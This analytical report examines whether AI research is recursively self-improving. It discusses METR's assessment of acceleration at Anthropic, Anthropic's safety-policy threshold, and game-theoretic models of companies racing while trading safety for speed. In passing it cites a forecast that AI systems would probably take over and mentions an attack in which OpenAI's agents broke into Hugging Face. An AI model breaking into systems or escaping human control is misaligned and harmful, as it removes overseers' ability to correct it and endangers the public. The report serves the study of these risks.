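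A shortage of training compute could also hold the loop back. In one set of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues review, pre-training algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. An automated laboratory with fixed hardware might therefore discover excellent algorithms and lack the machines to benefit from them. Another explanation for the gap, which Cunningham and colleagues also offer, is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept making models larger. On fixed hardware, they might look for a different kind.

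The supply of hardware can also grow. A company with better AI can earn or raise more money and buy more chips with it. This economic loop already operates, but it depends on factories, power supplies and planning permission. *The Economist* counted at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### Tasks that resist automation

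If AI did 90% of the research work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research could go at most ten times faster. With 99% automated, the limit would be a hundred times. The last few tasks therefore have a large effect on the speed of research, particularly if they involve judging which problems are worth working on, a skill that AI researchers call taste.

The same arithmetic applies to the parts of an AI system. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, making that process free only halves the total cost. Other parts have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, so they expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates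 and then stalls at a part that AI cannot improve. An observer could easily mistake a company's growth spurt for the start of an explosion.

They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in choosing a new architecture. The acceleration might then be confined to coding, mathematics and similar work, with little effect on the wider economy. Ord similarly argues that METR's measure, the length of task that an AI can complete, could go to infinity if AI systems became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, while they might still be worse than people at learning something new. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because AI may become superhuman early at attacking computer systems.

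The economist Tom Davidson and three colleagues modelled the automation of both software and hardware research. They found that an explosion was possible in principle despite tasks that resist automation, provided that automation spread fast enough for AI to take over those tasks before they slowed everything down. Chan and colleagues rely on this result but concede that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would hold progress back.

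### Training runs and data

A three-month training run sets a minimum generation time only if each improvement needs a new run. Developers can also improve a finished model repeatedly with further training or better tools. More efficient training might shorten the runs as well. If training became ten times as efficient, a three-month run could shrink to nine days, but the resulting model would be no better. To get a better one, the developer would have to use some of the gain for more training rather than a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

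Data may run short sooner. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Developers have responded by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. An AI agent can check much AI research in a similar way, by changing a training program, running it and seeing whether the result improved. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

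Specialists disagree about how much past progress depended on data. Some think most gains credited to better algorithms came from better data, for example from filtering internet text, which a developer can do only once. Others think better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, so a data shortage need not stop progress. If the first view is right, an automated laboratory could quickly exhaust the easy gains and would then depend on how well AI can produce new training material.

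### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate the current strength of the loop from published figures. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of people, compute and all other outside inputs stopped growing. That requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much AI capability improves when algorithms do, and how much research effort rises when AI capability improves.

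They put the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the second at 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. The third therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

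To see how close AI is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two moments 16 points apart. In early 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the threshold. The team thinks the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure would be even lower. They also think the gain per point has been rising, which would make sense if AI has only recently become good enough to do real research work.

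Ramez Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which leaves a bigger gap. The two results are closer than they seem, because they depend heavily on how much AI speeds people up. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that is about 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would need to be roughly three and a half to seven times stronger to reach 15%. With these lower numbers, the method of Cunningham and colleagues gives a result close to Naam's.

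Other reasonable inputs give the opposite result. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year across the whole training process, not threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the first quantity becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% would meet. But research effort may now be growing much faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation therefore cannot establish whether the companies meet the threshold.

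A feedback loop that cannot sustain itself still speeds up AI progress. If each 1% gain in AI produces a further 0.6%, which is roughly the ratio of 9 to 15, that 0.6% produces another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Progress from outside the loop, such as from more people and chips, is therefore multiplied by 2.5. On Naam's figures, each 1% produces only 0.1% to 0.2% more, for a total of 1.1% to 1.25%. Neither case is a hard takeoff, but companies would see a large acceleration in the first and barely notice one in the second.

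In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Cunningham and Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and meant it as a first draft. They listed many ways an acceleration could fizzle out but found overwhelming evidence for none of them, so they could not rule out a rapid and extended one. Whitfill helped produce the estimates of r, the study of compute bottlenecks and the calculation of the loop's present strength, so the three are not independent checks on one another.

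Ord doubts that measurements like these can confirm or rule out an explosion on their own. Whether one happens depends on the entire path of improvement, and a company can observe only the part it has already covered. The results also depend on the scale used. Chess programs have improved steadily on the standard rating scale, but the same improvement looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A loop close to the threshold could therefore appear to be on either side of it.

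Better data from the companies would still narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on the most important quantity, how much more research a laboratory gets from a more capable model. They also found no figures for the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers.

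## How far has self-improvement gone inside the companies?

Only the companies hold the records that could show how much more research they get from a better model. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let researchers from METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, compared the company's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025 and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Before the release, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

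### What METR saw

Anthropic invited METR to do the work but did not pay for it. METR is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers only that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it.

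The evidence METR saw from Anthropic included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met METR often. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own scores for them.

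METR's result depends heavily on the internal models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. They make it harder to argue, as someone looking only at released models could, that Claude Mythos brought a single jump in the spring and that progress then returned to its old rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times acceleration Anthropic estimated in the technical document for Haiku 5.5 because METR also counted newer models.

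Three new models in about four months do not prove that the generation time is very short. A company can start training a model before it has finished the last, and the public evidence does not show how much each model helped to build the next.

### How firm is "twice as fast"?

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Model scores began rising faster over time around October 2025. METR estimated the later rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

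The interval understates the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how difficult the test tasks are assumed to be relative to one another. When METR varied this assumption, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Not everyone on the team agreed that the rate had doubled.

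The estimate also falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models might have been less closely tuned to the tests. It also thought Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If so, some of the steepening is a recovery, and a company that was only closing a gap would produce a similar graph without any feedback loop. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the acceleration with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced that it was real, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

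Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR did write that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but readers cannot judge how much more.

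METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster, but this does not refute Ord's point. A company can expand its training compute at a steady average rate in large steps, and one such step inside a twelve-month window would make that year's line look steeper. More models, trained over a longer period, would help to distinguish a step from a trend. The three internal models have already shifted the evidence towards a trend.

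All these figures describe well-specified tasks, such as coding problems, which have a clear statement and an answer that someone can grade. METR said the index might exaggerate real improvement for this reason, but it also saw signs that the index might understate it. Rodriguez reports that AI systems' scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Models can keep improving after their scores get close to a test's maximum.

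### Why progress sped up

METR thought a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but did not think they could explain why it had lasted. It judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Its figure of 80% for AI's share is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

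Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The rest is mainly testimony and timing. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. The speed-up also began at about the time Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR thinks other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

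Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, described the debate over the findings in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter in which he gives his personal views. Some employees of rival companies, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, were sceptical. The sceptics complained that the redactions left too little rigorous evidence, or observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. Ball himself objects that METR ruled out only training compute. AI that writes software, designs experiments and produces artificial data runs on other machines, and every frontier developer has added an enormous number of them since 2025.

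If Ball is right, AI is still speeding up the research, but part of the gain comes from running much more of it. The pace would then depend on how fast a company could buy chips, and the loop would be less self-sustaining than one driven purely by software.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, and the second implies that the redacted methods work. But a company that wanted to look faster or safer than it was could give the same reasons, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

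### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the test scores show. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees answered by clicking an emoji, which took little thought, and partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for machines to run it.

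Earlier self-reports had similar problems. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned Anthropic's earlier figure of a fourfold productivity gain. A gain that large would mean the AI was worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, which the paper considered very unlikely. The technical workers METR (2026) surveyed typically reported a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4 to 2 times gain in the value of their work. The two can differ because people can use AI to do more of what is easy, or to do things they would not otherwise have thought worth the time.

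Code output is easier to count than productivity but no easier to interpret. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that each new line is as good and as concise as an old one, and found that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. If AI writes longer code, or code nobody would have bothered to write before, the gain is smaller.

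Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that doubling the pace of progress may require a very large gain for each researcher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that a model's capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms supplied half of the old rate of progress, their contribution would have to triple, and if they supplied two-thirds, it would have to grow 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

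Finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' time. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that only the researchers have sped up. The pace of discovery then rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster to hold the new pace. She estimates that they would need to be perhaps 10 times as fast by now. She stresses that this is very uncertain, though it is surprisingly close to the 12 from the Slack polls.

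The match does not confirm either number, because Cotra's 10 takes METR's doubling as given. Its size also depends on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally, and estimates of how well one can replace the other range from very well to not at all. Her reasoning is still useful for comparing smaller claims. On the same assumptions, and without allowing for ideas getting harder to find, researchers working three times as fast would make overall progress only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, which is close to Ord's reading of the scores.

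### What AI does not yet do alone

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up the work mainly as an assistant and only to a small extent through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon grow, including early cases in several parts of the training process. McCandlish summarised METR's view by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this, since Claude's share of the research work was still only 26% in August, up from almost zero early in the year.

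Benjamin Todd, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated these figures and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and that research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This kind of extrapolation assumes that the last quarter of the work is no harder to hand over than the first. Supervisors presumably handed over the easiest quarter first, so the later date deserves less trust than the earlier one.

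Ball distinguishes two kinds of recursion to argue that much of the alarm is misplaced. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make iron, or railways carried the equipment for laying more track. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI, on a large and quickly growing scale, and almost none of strong recursion. He also thinks letting AI control its own development without real human oversight would be a bad idea, and supports laws against it.

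Ball supports this reading by asking who specifies the "well-specified tasks" in METR's conclusion, and he suspects that human researchers and managers do. He misreads the phrase, which refers to the tests METR used to compare the models, not to the research that Anthropic's AI carries out. But METR's interviews show people directing most of the work, which supports his conclusion.

The distinction matters more for control than for speed. While people choose the problems and check the results, the time this takes limits how fast the company can go, which makes a takeoff within days unlikely. Weak recursion could still compress several years of progress into one. Ball expects that it could make the most capable systems considerably riskier within about a year, for example in chemistry and biology. A company could pass from one kind to the other gradually, as it hands more of the choosing and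 checking to AI, without any single decision that outsiders would notice.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) by March 2028. A target and a company's description of its own progress are weak evidence of how fast OpenAI's research is going now.

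### Anthropic's line for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for this kind of progress. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects that its overall capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. By that point, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor what happens inside its own AI development.

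In May, METR (2026) had already found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section used an employee survey that provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The section also missed the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

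In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa, METR also read a private version that was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

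The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so the company's August statement was literally defensible but left out some of what the company knew. When a threshold is set at a round number, a company with a central estimate of 1.97 and a range of 1.5 to 2.8 can say in good faith that it has not crossed it, and can keep saying so for as long as the uncertainty lasts.

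A few days before METR published, Anthropic addressed the same question in the prospectus for its stock market listing, writing that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress. This is weak evidence about timing, since companies use such documents to warn investors of risks that may never arise. Cotra argued, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic had already met the definition. Under the policy, Anthropic need only expect a doubling, so it does not have to wait until it has measured one. But the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, and METR compared recent progress with a period that it suspected was unusually slow. Comparing with an earlier, faster period would make the ratio smaller.

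Anthropic appears to have since concluded that it has crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company said so in its latest filing, citing both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. By her account, it has said only that it is evaluating the implications. In early November, McCandlish had promised that a report with the company's own analysis, and new safety and security measures, would follow within weeks.

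Two years of progress in one year would cross the line, but that alone is not a hard takeoff. It is a large acceleration that still leaves outsiders months to respond, provided they learn of it. Anthropic's internal estimate was close to that rate in August, and the public learned this in November.

### How researchers reacted

Many professionals in the field had not expected so much acceleration so soon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says that he was seriously wrong, and that METR's report makes superhuman AI within one to two years look much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance that a company builds superhuman AI within the next year at about one in three, and thinks that AI systems would then probably take over. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, ahead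 of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The AI Futures Project also brought its forecast forward sharply because of the report.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly. He thought the companies' own staff had been saying the same thing for months, and that anyone who now had to change their mind a lot had made a mistake earlier. Ball reported that some prominent people in AI safety said METR's findings had made them feel physically ill. He thinks the fear of runaway self-improvement has become "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified", though he also says the people who have this fear have been right about a good deal so far.

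Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all reacted to the same report, most of which they could not read, and they share many assumptions about where AI is heading, so their changes of mind are not independent pieces of evidence. Their surprise shows that their earlier models underestimated the speed of AI progress, at least for Anthropic, but not that their new models are right.

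The largest remaining disagreement is over whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra says that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superhuman AI within a year. A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining, because a weaker loop could also double the pace and then hold it there. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this and changed its view several times during the work. It thought the acceleration might itself be increasing, and could not rule out much faster progress within six months.

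## Would a company chasing market dominance trade caution for speed?

If nothing technical slows Anthropic over the next year, much depends on whether it and its rivals would choose to slow down. They have business reasons both to hurry and to be careful.

### Why a company would want to close the loop

A better model attracts customers, whose payments buy compute that helps make a still better model. This cycle is clearest in Anthropic's accounts, which the company published in October when it applied to sell shares to the public. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost more than ten times revenue in 2023 and 1.6 times revenue in 2025, so investors had to pay for much of it. In the first half of 2026 these costs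 were only 48% of revenue, so customers' payments could cover them.

Sales shift quickly when a rival releases a better model. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew only about 45% in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after Astra's launch, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The two accounts agree, though one is a blogger's explanation and the other a sales pitch.

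OpenAI had felt the same pressure from Google. When Google's Gemini 3 impressed users in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* reports that he paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Delaying these new sources of income is evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry, but not that it reduced safety work.

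Anthropic has also committed to spending about $901 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to the German market report *Anthropic-IPO*. About $71 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, while four quarters at the third quarter's revenue of $17 billion would bring in $68 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slow growth could strain the company's finances, because most of its infrastructure costs are fixed while customers pay by use. The danger is not immediate, because Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has raised much more since. But to keep paying for compute, it needs models that customers prefer.

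According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals without it. People still directed about three-quarters of its research work in August, so the plan involves handing most of that work to AI.

A company can also benefit from a model before anyone outside knows about it, as with Anthropic's three internal models. A model that only employees use does not need filters against misuse by the public, and rivals cannot test it or learn from its answers. The company gives up sales from the model, but its researchers can use it to build the next one.

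### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a team would give up to finish first. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

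A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), which measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill if μ is 1, and a tenth of that difference if μ is 10.

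Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They begin with a race in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if this team wins, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives:

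s = μ / (e × n)

This holds while μ is smaller than e × n. If μ is larger, every team takes full precautions. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%.

Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and therefore less likely to suffer from its own recklessness. But a given cut in safety still improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount, however many rivals it has.

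If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x / (e × n − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams take the most risk because they need it most to win. If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and the leader chooses s = gap / e, again up to 1. At full enmity, the second team would drop all its precautions to win, so the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. At lower enmity, the second team would rather let a fairly careful leader win, so the leader can take more precautions.

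The chance of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all the possible winners. At full enmity (e = 1), the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results:

| Importance of skill, μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
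| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

In the two-team race at μ = 2, the risk can rise when teams know where they stand. If neither team knows, both take full precautions, because skill is likely to decide the race and cutting them would add risk for little gain. If they learn that they are almost level, the leader has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. With a large lead it could be careful, but close races are common enough to bring the average risk to 42%.

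There are exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When enmity is lower, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. With two teams, the importance of skill (μ) at 1 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, 42% if both also know each other's, and 0% if neither knows even its own.

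Frontier developers publish test scores and watch each other's releases, so they are probably closer to the race in which everyone knows every team's capability. A lead of two months or less, as Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February, would leave little room for precautions in this model. Keeping internal AI systems secret moves the companies towards the race in which each team knows only its own capability. At full enmity, that lowers the risk in the model, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing what is happening. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by merging, sharing technology or building trust, and they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

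The percentages depend on the chosen values of μ and e, which nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. The model also has a single finish line and leaves out customers, courts and governments. It assumes that safety only slows a team down, but a company that makes its AI systems more dependable may also sell more of them. Its most useful result is that teams can take large risks without any of them being unusually reckless, since each is responding sensibly to the others.

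### Why the prospect of ruin may not be enough

A catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it, which ought to make its managers careful. Armstrong and colleagues include this loss in their model, where a disaster is worth 0 to the winner. But when enmity between teams is at its maximum, losing the race is also worth 0, so a team that expects to lose gives up nothing by taking more risk.

The game theorist Conitzer (2026) examines the objection with a simpler game in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. He treats this as pressing a button, although he recognises that in practice companies hand the work over to AI gradually. Pressing the button gives the player who does it a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. If both press, each suffers expected damage of 2r.

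If r is 3/2, pressing the button does a player more harm than good, whatever the other does, so neither should press and the objection is right. If r is 1/4, both players gain when both press. If r is 3/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by pressing, whatever the other does, but when both press, each loses 1/2, and both would have been better off if neither had. The dilemma exists for any r between 1/2 and 1, so it requires managers who believe the danger to themselves is serious but smaller than the benefit.

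Conitzer then supposes that the risks do not add together, perhaps because self-improving AI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second attempt would then make matters no worse. At r = 3/2, neither player would now press the button if sure that the other would not. But if the other presses, a player who holds back suffers the full damage of 3/2 with no benefit, while a player who joins in loses only 1/2. Both players pressing is therefore an equilibrium, and so is neither pressing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which the best outcome requires each side to trust the other to cooperate.

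Conitzer compares AI companies racing each other to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each tenant thinks that if the other is going to light candles anyway, they might as well light their own. Conitzer finds this outcome crazy, and the best explanation he can think of is habit. The tenants used to light tiny candles, and now that only large ones are on sale, each still expects the other to light them. AI companies have likewise become used to everyone pushing ahead.

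Conitzer's r covers only the damage to the two players. Most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people, and a company can lose no more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market. If it took a step with a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion, the expected loss to the world would be $1 trillion, but the expected loss to shareholders would be at most 1% of $1.3 trillion, or $13 billion. The step would be a good bet for shareholders if it were likely to add more than $13 billion to the company's value, even though it would be a very bad bet for everyone else.

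Insurance does not close this gap. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident involving its models, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. The omission is not surprising, since a prospectus is written for investors, but there is no comparable document for the people who would bear most of the harm.

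A disaster that killed everyone would kill a company's managers too, and limited liability would not protect them. They might still go ahead because they thought the risk was low. If several companies honestly estimate the same danger, some will guess too low, and the company with the lowest estimate has the least reason to wait. If it goes ahead, the others have to decide how to respond to a race that has already started.

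Managers may also believe that their rivals are less careful about safety. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes a similar argument in Anthropic's prospectus, that the company must make AI more powerful to make it safer. A company's belief that its rivals are less careful may be sincere and even correct, but if every company believed this about the others, they would all have a reason to hurry.

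### Commercial reasons for caution

Customers want products that work, so a company that depends on a limited number of large customers has a lot to lose from one bad incident. Huxiu reports that more than 11,900 customers each spend over $100,000 with Anthropic, and that its net revenue retention rate is about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Anthropic told investors that it could lose customers and revenue and face financial liabilities if its models were used harmfully. Because AI insurance is hard to get, the company would have to pay for many accidents itself, which gives it a good reason to prevent the ones it could survive.

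These incentives work best for faults that customers notice. In Karnofsky's scenario, companies remove such faults while more serious ones go undetected. Customers also have little influence over internal deployment. If a model misbehaves while helping to build its successor, no customer will cancel a contract over it unless someone makes the incident public.

Selling AI also takes up machines that researchers want. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed this mainly on $5 billion of compute that it had to buy at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. A company this short of machines cannot give them all to AI researchers without leaving customers unserved. Serving customers may therefore slow the loop even if nobody intends to be cautious.

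However, this brake could fail if sales fell. Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses it. One set of agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If customers left, the company would still be paying for idle machines and would have a strong reason to build a better model quickly. It could also divert machines from customers to research if its managers thought winning the race was worth a few months of lost sales.

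### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), by the news site Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

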